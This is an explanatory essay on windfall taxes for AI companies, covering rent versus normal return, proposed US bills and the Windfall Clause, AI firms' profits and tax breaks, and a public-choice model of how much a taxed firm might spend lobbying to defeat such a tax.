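# Windfall taxes on AI firms and the risk that the taxed firms capture them

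## Windfall profits, lobbying and regulatory capture explained

A windfall tax is a tax on profit above a set threshold. Governments have mostly used it on oil companies, mines and banks, often after a jump in prices or interest rates that the firms did little to cause. Some lawmakers and researchers now want a windfall tax on AI, because they expect a handful of firms to earn enormous profits from it while many workers lose income. No government appears to levy such a tax yet. One objection is that very rich firms can use their money and access to weaken the tax or to turn the government's other rules in their favor.

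Governments are interested in new taxes partly because they depend so much on taxing wages. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the US government will collect about $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, tax revenue could fall.

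### Rent and the normal return

Economists split a firm's profit into two parts. The normal return is the profit an investor needs to be willing to invest, given the risk. Economic rent is profit above the minimum needed to keep capital and effort in their present use. (It has only a distant connection with what a tenant pays.)

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, and its investors could get 10 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk. The normal return is then $10 million a year. If the data center earns $40 million a year, the $30 million above the normal return is rent. A 50 percent tax on profit above $10 million takes $15 million and leaves $25 million, which is far more than the investors required, so the company builds anyway. A data center that costs the same but earns $12 million a year has $2 million of rent. The tax takes $1 million and leaves $11 million, so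 the company builds that one too. As long as the rate is below 100 percent, a tax on rent alone doesn't stop a company from building a project that would be worth building without the tax.

That result depends on setting the threshold for windfall profits correctly. The table shows each project's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, under three taxes. Investors need a yearly profit of $10 million from a project.

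| | Strong project | Weak project |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax | 40 | 12 |
| 50% tax on profit above 10 | 25 | 11 |
| 50% tax on profit above 5 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
| 21% tax on all profit | 31.6 | 9.5 |

In the last two rows, the company abandons the weak project because it drops below 10. In one row the government sets the threshold below the normal return, and in the other it taxes both the normal return and the rent at a rate equal to the US federal corporate rate.

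Risk makes it harder to separate a windfall from the return investors need. Suppose a $100 million project has even odds of earning $40 million a year or losing $10 million. It earns $15 million on average, enough for investors who require $10 million. A 50 percent tax on profit above $10 million takes $15 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one. The average falls to $7.5 million, so investors won't fund the project. To avoid deterring them, the government would also have to cover half of any shortfall below $10 million, which means paying the company $10 million a year in the bad case. The average would then be $12.5 million. A tax written after the winners are known is unlikely to include payments to companies that fell short.

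Separating windfalls from payment for risk is harder for AI than for oil. When a war doubles the oil price, producers earn extra profit that played no part in their decision to invest. Investors in AI companies hoped for enormous profits and knew that many of the companies might fail. Some of what looks like a windfall in a surviving firm is therefore payment for that risk, and nobody can say with much confidence how much. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel accept that, in theory, a tax on a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. But they write that today's tax system has trouble catching such windfalls and that any real revenue may be years away. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively across the whole economy.

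### Windfall taxes, ordinary taxes and promises

An ordinary corporate tax applies to all of a firm's taxable profit, including the normal return, and usually at the same rate in every industry. A windfall tax, also called an excess profits tax, applies only to profit above a threshold and is often limited to one industry.

News reports can blur the difference, because an ordinary tax also brings in a windfall when profits soar. In South Korea, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix have made record profits from the demand for AI hardware. *South Korea plans future fund from chip tax windfall* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government plans to put the resulting windfall in tax revenue into a "future response fund" that would pay for AI investment and measures against inequality. Korean politicians have also discussed going further and sharing out the chipmakers' excess profits themselves, a debate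 described in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026). Business and labor disagree sharply about how far the state should go in claiming company earnings.

An AI firm could also sign a Windfall Clause, a proposed kind of contract in which it promises in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits. Legislatures don't have to pass the clause and can't repeal it, but it binds only the firms that choose to sign.

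A tax also needs a base, the thing that the government taxes. For AI, the base could be profit, revenue, company shares, or tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token or a robot well enough to tax it. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government. Profit is a more familiar base, but it has weaknesses too, since a company reports one profit figure to its investors and another to the tax authorities. A single carve-out, meaning an exemption, allowance or definition that removes some firms or income from a tax, can matter more to a company than the headline rate.

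### Who earns the profits now

So far, companies that sell chips and computing power have made far more money from AI than those best known for building models. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper published in October by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) among the unprofitable firms, which therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are highly profitable.

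Newer results mostly support this. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its net income was $65.3 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. Few investors would need a margin close to that to stay in the business, so a good part of it is probably rent.

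OpenAI, at the other extreme, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter but "remains far off from profitability", according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss, its loss before items such as interest and tax, topped $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before.

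Anthropic is a closer call, because whether it is profitable depends on the measure used. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge for the higher value of notes that convert into its shares. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the operating loss as $693 million. Anthropic's own adjusted figure, which leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts, was a profit of $1.6 billion. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the third-quarter figures from the company's amended filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic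 Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. Cash flow is the wrong measure for a tax on profit, though it is a useful guide to what the company can afford.

A windfall tax on model builders alone would have collected little or nothing in 2026. One that covered the chip and cloud companies would have had plenty of profit to tax, but Alphabet and Meta also earn a great deal from advertising, and Amazon from retail, so someone would have to decide which of their profits count as AI profits.

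These companies already pay much less than the 21 percent rate suggests. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group in Washington, reports in *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) that Microsoft saved the most in 2025, at $18.7 billion. Alphabet saved $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion, Meta $13.7 billion and Nvidia $6.8 billion. The sixth company is a bank, JPMorgan Chase. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the carmaker Tesla together paid 4.9 percent of their $315 billion in US profits in tax. That is low even for big companies. The 706 corporations in ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* paid 10.4 percent on average, the lowest rate the group has found in over 40 years of such studies.

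Much of the gap comes from a 2025 tax break that lets a company deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment immediately, instead of over the years in which it wears out. There is a respectable economic case for this, because an immediate write-off brings an ordinary corporate tax closer to a tax on rent. Suppose the company with the weak project could deduct the whole $100 million immediately from its other profits. At a 21 percent rate, it would save $21 million in tax and have only $79 million of its own money in the data center. The $9.5 million it keeps each year is 12 percent of $79 million, the same return as with no tax, so it builds. If the company can also deduct the interest on money it borrowed for the project, the tax system begins to subsidize the investment. The write-off also lets a company that keeps spending more on chips keep postponing its tax bill, and a windfall tax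 that used the ordinary definition of taxable profit would have the same gap.

### Lobbying, rent-seeking and capture

Lobbying means paid efforts to persuade lawmakers or officials. Spending on elections is separate and has its own laws. Much lobbying is unobjectionable. Officials who write rules for data centers need to hear from people who run them, and charities and unions lobby too.

Rent-seeking means spending resources to gain or keep income through political favor instead of production. A chipmaker is rent-seeking if it pays lobbyists to keep a rival's chips out of the country. The high margins it earns because its chips are better are also rent, but earning them is not rent-seeking. Economists object to rent-seeking because the favor usually costs someone else money and because the lawyers and lobbyists who fought over it could have spent their time making something.

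Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which firms steer a public rule or agency towards their own interests when it is meant to govern them. Lobbying leaves records, at least where the law requires disclosure. Capture is harder to observe, because researchers have to show that a rule favors the firm, that the firm's efforts caused this and that the public lost by it. Low tax bills alone do not prove that AI companies captured the tax code. The write-offs have saved these companies billions, but Congress did not design them specifically for the AI boom, as Faler (2026) points out in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*.

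Firms can capture a windfall tax in more than one place. The most visible is the tax law itself. A firm might persuade the legislature to set the threshold just above its expected profit, or to add an exemption for research spending that covers most of its activities. Few people read the statute closely, but anyone who does can find such a clause.

Firms can capture the agency that collects the tax without changing the law. Tax officials would have to decide how much of a cloud company's profit comes from AI, and what price is fair when one part of the company sells computing power to another. The company knows far more about both than the officials do, and it can hire away the best of them. A series of generous rulings could cost the public as much as an exemption written into the law, with no vote and little publicity.

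A firm might also pay the tax in full and use its influence on other rules, for instance to delay a requirement for safety tests before it releases a new model. The public's loss may then be unrelated to revenue, and drafting the tax better would not prevent it. A finance ministry that relies on the firm's payments might even side with the firm.

### A larger stake, and the means to act on it

One of the two worries critics have about windfall taxes and capture is that the tax gives firms a larger stake in politics. For the data center that earns $40 million a year, the government's 50 percent tax on rent means that $15 million a year depends on where the law sets the threshold and how it defines profit. The owner therefore has a new reason to spend money on changing either.

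The other worry is that a tax on profit comes after the firm has grown powerful and leaves most of that power in place. Of the $25 million the owner has after paying the tax, investors require only $10 million, which leaves $15 million of rent every year. The owner also keeps the data center, the expertise and the contacts with officials. The tax did not create these resources, and without it the owner would have $30 million of rent to spend.

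A higher rate gives a firm more reason to fight the tax but leaves it less profit to fight with. At 90 percent, the firm would have $27 million a year at stake in the law and only $3 million of rent left to spend opposing it. Ramzanali lists checking concentrated economic and political power among the long-standing uses of taxation, and a steep rate would serve that purpose best if it survived. But a firm can also pay lobbyists with money raised from investors. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, nearly all of it from investors, and a tax on profits would not have touched that money.

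## The taxes and clauses proposed for AI profits

Most of the AI taxes that members of Congress have proposed are not taxes on profit, so they would also apply to companies that have a lot of money but no profit yet. Only one of the 34 options Ramzanali lists is a windfall profits tax. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed such a tax along with two others. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants half the shares of every large AI company. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tax tokens or sales, and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would tax data center revenue. The Windfall Clause is older than all of these proposals.

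### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract with a distributor, an organization that would receive their payments and spend them for the common good. A company that signed would owe nothing until its yearly profit before income tax passed 0.1 percent of world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce in that year. Substantial payments would start at 1 percent, the level the paper treats as a windfall.

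They offer the schedule below as an illustration. It works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. The last column gives the donation from a company whose profit equals 10 percent of world output.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Donation, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
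| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Total | | 1.809% |

The company would owe about 1.81 percent of world output, which is 18 percent of its profit. *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay by Huang and Manning that criticizes the clause, mistakenly gives the donation as about 1.81 percent of the profit, a tenth of the correct share. Correcting the figure doesn't resolve their main complaint, that the clause takes effect only after one company has become enormously powerful. The company would still keep profits worth 8.2 percent of world output. In a world economy of $268 trillion, the figure O'Keefe and colleagues use for 2060, it would give away $4.8 trillion a year and keep about $22 trillion.

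When the clause was proposed, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits reached the 1 percent bracket. Nvidia probably reaches it now. Its latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, or $261 billion a year at the same pace. The bracket starts at 0.1 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold is about $120 billion. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe 1 percent of its profit above that threshold, or about $1.4 billion, which is half a percent of its total profit. The 20 percent rate wouldn't apply until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion.

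The high threshold keeps the expected cost of signing the clause low. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Because the chance was small and the date distant, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The low figure matters legally because American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a commitment by what the directors could expect when they made it.

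But the cost of signing rises with the likelihood of a windfall. If the chance is 10 percent, the same calculation gives $6.5 billion. Companies are therefore most likely to sign while few people expect a windfall.

The contract would fix the rates, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the money would be used. They want distributors to spend it effectively and fairly, free of improper influence. They also want AI companies to feel comfortable with the arrangement, which would give those companies some say in where the money goes.

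A company might also sign a windfall clause in the hope of avoiding a tax. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues count lower political risk among the benefits of signing, since governments may be less inclined to tax or seize a company that has promised to share its profits. They add that the clause could release a company from its payments if these and its taxes together became too heavy. No AI company appears to have signed such a clause, and it is uncertain whether anyone could enforce one against a company rich enough to owe payments under it.

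### Taxes on profit

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. It would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). One would apply to the "excess profits" of AI firms, another to revenue from digital advertising, and the third to the use of AI, measured by the data it generates. Roll Call gives no threshold or rate for the excess profits tax, and Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the three taxes would raise when Roll Call asked.

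Who pays a windfall tax depends on how the law defines excess profit. Lawmakers could define it as profit above what a company used to earn, or above a normal return on its capital. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit was about double that of a year earlier, so a comparison with the previous year would count roughly half of it as excess. A comparison with a 10 percent return on capital would probably count much more, because Nvidia designs chips but doesn't own the expensive factories that make them. A rule based on past profits would favor companies that have been very profitable for years over companies like Anthropic, which has mostly made losses and would see almost any profit counted as excess.

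The revenue would go into an AI Horizon Fund, a dedicated trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026). Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. The money would support small businesses, pay for routes into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks.

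A council of AI experts, some of them from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. The benefit floor leaves the council little choice, but the bill also lists "community benefits" and reducing the harms of AI among the fund's purposes, and those could cover many projects.

Companies can avoid a national profit tax by booking their profits in countries with lower rates. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* therefore proposes building on a tax agreement that more than 140 countries have negotiated through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The Windfall Trust works on sharing the gains from AI, but its proposed tax would apply to large multinationals in any industry.

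The existing agreement sets a minimum effective tax rate of 15 percent for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The Windfall Trust proposes raising the minimum over time, perhaps to 25 percent. Its rough estimate of the extra revenue is at least $400 billion a year. Each government would spend its share as it liked.

The agreement would also let countries where a company has customers tax part of its profit, even if it has no office there. They could tax a quarter of residual profit, meaning profit above 10 percent of revenue, and the Windfall Trust would raise that share to as much as half. If an AI company makes $40 billion in profit on revenue of $100 billion, its residual profit is $30 billion. Its customers' countries could tax a total of $7.5 billion of that profit under the agreement, or $15 billion if the share were half. A country with a tenth of the company's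 sales could tax $750 million or $1.5 billion of profit. The change would move taxable profit between countries without raising the total.

Residual profit, meaning profit above 10 percent of revenue, resembles rent, but that threshold has no fixed relation to the return that investors need on their capital. If investors require a 10 percent return on a $100 million data center, and it makes $10 million in profit on $25 million in sales, none of that profit is rent, yet $7.5 million of it would count as residual.

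Politics is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. American objections have stalled the part of the agreement that favors customers' countries. The minimum tax is going ahead but will not apply to American multinationals, which include most of the companies likely to earn an AI windfall. The Windfall Trust concedes that its plan is a long-term strategy.

### Taxes on sales and tokens

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, a company would pay the higher of 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processed in a year and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with related companies. A company would owe the tax even while losing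 money. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

The revenue calculation would give the higher amount unless a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue. That could happen if the company gave away much of its service or used its models mainly for its own work. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that came from AI services, OpenAI would have owed at least $300 million for the quarter, despite its losses.

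Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because the developer may never sell anything. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar says the company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Someone would have to judge whether it had, and a company that installs a model and hires fewer people the next year could give several other reasons for the drop in hiring.

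*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates of 2 and 3 percent apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise when it goes higher. The bill uses a measure of unemployment that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. Since the increase is automatic, companies that wanted to stop it would have to persuade Congress to change the law, which is usually harder than persuading Congress to do nothing.

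But PRIA's summary says the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. A sudden wave of layoffs might look like one, and companies could then ask for relief just when the tax was highest and the money was most needed.

All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency's officials would award competitive grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits, which would use them to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage and paid leave.

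Kelly's tax on AI use also depends on counting units. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. That is roughly 1,700 words of plain text, while a one-megabyte picture is about 100 units. If the tax counts only what a model produces, a company whose model worked for hours on a hard problem and returned one page would owe almost nothing for that work, but far more for a batch of pictures.

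Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, instead proposes an excise tax on data center operators, with the money used to help workers. He released draft text on October 23, 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft would also end several existing tax breaks for data centers, including the immediate write-off of equipment and the credit for research and development. Wyden released a separate bill the same day, with three Democratic co-sponsors, that would expand unemployment insurance and support people who retrain after losing work to AI.

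A white paper that Wyden published in August proposed taxing the gross revenue of data centers at "a low single-digit rate". In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, Michel (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied a 3 percent rate to a hypothetical $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin, or $33 million in profit before tax. The new tax would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where Michel puts existing taxes at 80 percent of profit, the operator would have no profit left.

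Santa Clara is the most heavily taxed of the 12 places Michel compares. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise from 24 to 44 percent. Michel also assumes that the operator pays the whole tax, although it could probably pass some of the cost on to customers when computing power is scarce.

His broader objection is harder to answer. A tax of 3 percent on revenue takes 30 percent of the profit from a company with a 10 percent margin, but only about 5 percent from one with a margin like Nvidia's. A windfall tax takes a larger share from the more profitable company. Casar's tax has the same problem as Wyden's.

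Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* summarizes narrower measures from other members of Congress. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill in July that would end the immediate write-off for data centers. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of power capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could pay for affordable housing, public lands, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup. Electricity use is easy to meter, but it does not show whether a company is earning a windfall.

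### Taxes paid in shares

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is an equity levy, a tax that companies pay in shares instead of cash. It would take half the equity of any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that AI in this sense includes data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and services based on large models. Companies that passed the threshold later would pay then, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

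A company worth $1 trillion would hand over shares worth $500 billion even if it had never made a profit. From then on, the public would own half of the company's earnings, including the normal return. Taking half the shares couldn't discourage investment in the existing data centers and models, because investors have already paid for them. It could make investors wary of the next project if they feared another levy.

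New share issues would be a more immediate problem. Half of any new shares a company issued would also go to the government, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*. A company that sold $1 billion of new shares to pay for a data center would have to give the government another $1 billion in shares, so the data center would have to be worth about $2 billion before the existing owners broke even. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or spending their own profits, which is much easier for Microsoft than for a young company that depends on investors' money. The rule also covers shares for employees.

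Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and nobody has a clean way to do that at a company like Amazon. Every year, the commerce secretary would adjust the amount of training computation that makes a model large enough to count. A company that failed to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty. That penalty is negligible next to $500 billion, so the government would have to rely on its power to collect the shares.

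The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The president would nominate its seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The shares carry votes, so officials would help run companies that other officials regulate. The fund would pay Americans a dividend of 5 percent a year, but Axios notes that it couldn't sell any shares and that the bill doesn't specify where the cash would come from. If the 5 percent refers to the value of the shares, the $500 billion stake would require $25 billion a year. The company would have to pay very large dividends, or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere. The fund could also pay for priorities such as education, health care and housing, and Congress would decide the details.

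AI companies have also suggested wealth funds. Leddy notes in an account of the Sanders bill that OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI, and that Anthropic has called for "national sovereign wealth funds". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, the same as Casar's starting rate. He called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", though not in his own economic interest.

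Such endorsements commit the companies to little, because a wealth fund can get its shares as gifts, buy them at the market price or take them by law. If the government buys newly issued shares, taxpayers give the company money and share the loss if its value falls. Under Sanders's bill the existing owners receive nothing for half of their company, so an executive can sincerely want a public fund and still fight that bill. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership plans, and neither replied.

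The White House has also been considering public stakes in AI companies, on a smaller scale than Sanders has proposed, according to Axios. President Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one.

### What lawmakers would still have to decide

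None of these proposals has become law, and none of the bills appears to have got beyond committee. Casar's bill has three Democratic co-sponsors and went to two House committees in August, according to Policy Soup's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Kelly's and Sanders's bills had no co-sponsors in late September. Wyden's data center tax is still a discussion draft. The introduced bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Their control also ends in January, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

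Casar's bill settles more in advance than the others because it sets the rate by formula and commits the money to a defined program. Sanders's bill has a simple rate, but it would give officials continuing power over the companies, which would then have a continuing reason to influence those officials. The table's ratings are rough judgments of how much would be left for politicians and officials to decide after adoption.

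| Measure | Settled in advance | Left for later, and who decides | How much is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Donation rates, once a company signs | Use of the money: distributors, under terms the companies accept | Little for governments, much for distributors |
| Kelly's three taxes | What the taxes cover; $30 billion advance; minimum unemployment benefits | Projects within broad aims: the fund's council | Moderate |
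| Sanders's equity levy | Half of all shares; $200 million threshold; 5% dividend | Which models count: commerce secretary. Votes on the shares: commissioners. Other spending: Congress | Much |
| Casar's tax on tokens or revenue | Starting rates; link to unemployment; types of job | Detailed rules and emergency relief: Treasury. Grants: Work Protection Administration | Moderate |
| Wyden's data center tax | Tax on operators; loss of several tax breaks | Final terms of the draft: Congress | Much, while it remains a draft |
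| Windfall Trust's global tax | Existing €750 million threshold and 15% minimum | Higher minimum, division between countries and spending: more than 140 governments | Nearly everything |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's wealth funds | The idea of public wealth funds for AI | Size, source of the shares, control and payouts: governments and companies | Nearly everything |

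## How a tax changes the return on buying influence

A company that would owe billions of dollars under one of these bills has an obvious reason to spend money on stopping it. How much it would spend, and whether its total political spending would rise, are harder to predict because a tax on profit also makes some other political favors less valuable. Public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and firms respond to incentives as people in markets do, offers a way to analyze both effects.

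The economist Gordon Tullock argued in a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft that people use up time and money trying to capture transfers. Economists had tended to treat a transfer as no loss to society, since one person gains what another loses. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) credits Tullock with the first statement of this loss. When a burglar steals a television, someone still has the television, but the burglar's time and the neighbors' spending on locks are lost. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) also counts what people spend to prevent transfers away from themselves. A windfall tax transfers money away from the taxed firms, so the time and money spent fighting over it are a loss to society even if the tax deters no investment.

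Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) studied governments that rationed imports. Where they allotted import licenses by factory capacity, an owner could gain by building capacity that would stand idle. Krueger estimated that rents from licenses and other controls came to 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that import licenses alone were worth about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. In her model, newcomers keep joining the competition for licenses until the resources they waste are worth about as much as the rents. But no newcomer can compete to have Nvidia's tax bill reduced, so a company defending its own profit can stop spending when another dollar of lobbying would save it less than a dollar in tax. That may be long before it has spent as much as the tax would cost.

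### Few companies, many taxpayers

AI companies can have political influence even though they can't vote and taxpayers vastly outnumber them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler explained how industries gain such influence. Political parties need money and workers as well as votes, and most voters learn little about any one bill because it matters little to them. If a politician refuses subsidies to ten large industries, all ten will try to elect someone else, while the voters who saved a few dollars on each subsidy may not notice. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

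Heavy taxes on a single industry are an awkward case for this theory, although Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, says such a theory must explain taxes and subsidies too. Stigler calls these burdens exceptional, giving whiskey and playing cards as examples. He thinks the same theory can explain them, because the wealth, numbers and ease of organizing that help an industry also help its opponents.

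Stigler's own evidence is mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits where more farmers had trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. When he tried to explain why some states licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations earlier than other states did, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A critic writing in ProMarket calls the "as a rule" claim false and would accept "in some important cases" instead. The economist Sam Peltzman also prefers a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*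 (2022). The weaker claim is enough to make capture a serious worry for a windfall tax, but not to make it the likely outcome.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the larger group often fails to organize. He disagreed with an early political scientist, Arthur Bentley, who had imagined a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were ruining the roads at everyone else's expense. Bentley thought the mass of taxpayers was "bound to win" eventually. Olson saw no reason to assume so, since a taxpayer who does nothing gets the same road as one who campaigns for it.

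In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) considers a tax loophole that would benefit two large firms equally. Each firm gets half of the benefit from its own lobbying, which may be enough to make lobbying worthwhile even if the other firm does nothing. With ten firms, each gets a tenth. With a million, no firm has much reason to lobby. A $5 billion tax might matter greatly to the one company that pays it, but it is worth only $50 to each of 100 million households.

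### How much a company would spend

A simple model shows what these incentives could mean in dollars. A company faces a tax liability L, which covers all the payments it expects to make while the tax lasts, valued in today's money. It spends x on influence. The chance that the tax survives is

p(x) = k / (k + x)

where k is the amount of spending that cuts the chance to one half. If k is $50 million, the chance is 100 percent with no spending, 50 percent with $50 million and 33 percent with $100 million. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

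The company wants to minimize its expected tax plus its spending, p(x)L + x. It should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected tax by exactly one dollar, which happens when kL / (k + x)² = 1. Solving for x gives

x* = √(kL) − k

as long as L is greater than k. If L is smaller, the company does better to spend nothing and pay the tax.

If k is $50 million and the liability is $5 billion, the company spends $450 million on influence and the tax has a 10 percent chance of surviving. The first dollar spent reduces the expected tax by about $100. If the liability is $20 billion, the company spends $950 million and the chance falls to 5 percent. Quadrupling the liability therefore only doubles the government's expected revenue, from $500 million to $1 billion.

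Olson's argument changes these figures a lot. If ten companies owe equal shares of the $5 billion and each considers only its own share, they spend a total of $108 million and the tax has a 32 percent chance of surviving. If a hundred companies owe $50 million each, none of them spends anything and the tax survives. Companies can get around this by sharing lobbying costs through a trade association. They may not need to if one company owes much more than the rest, because it will pay for most of the lobbying and the others will benefit for free. A company that wants a carve-out only for itself keeps the whole benefit, however many others owe the tax.

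The formula is only an illustration, and nobody knows how spending really affects an AI tax's chance of survival. The table compares the formula with two equally simple ones. In one, every $50 million spent on lobbying halves the tax's chance of survival. In the other, lobbying can't threaten half of the tax, perhaps because that half is popular or simple to enforce, and the original formula applies to the rest.

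| How spending affects the tax | Liability | Company spends | Share of the tax expected to survive | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | $5 billion | $450 million | 10% | $500 million |
| Original formula | $20 billion | $950 million | 5% | $1 billion |
| Every $50 million halves the chance | $5 billion | $306 million | 1.4% | $72 million |
| Every $50 million halves the chance | $20 billion | $406 million | 0.4% | $72 million |
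| Half of the tax is safe | $5 billion | $304 million | 57% | $2.9 billion |
| Half of the tax is safe | $20 billion | $657 million | 54% | $10.7 billion |

Quadrupling the liability therefore adds nothing to expected revenue under one assumption and nearly quadruples it under another. Revenue could even fall. If a $1 billion campaign were certain to defeat the tax and cheaper campaigns had no effect, a company that owed $900 million would pay the tax, while a company that owed $5 billion would fund the campaign and pay no tax. In every case a larger liability gives the company at least as much reason to lobby, but the effect on revenue depends on how well lobbying works.

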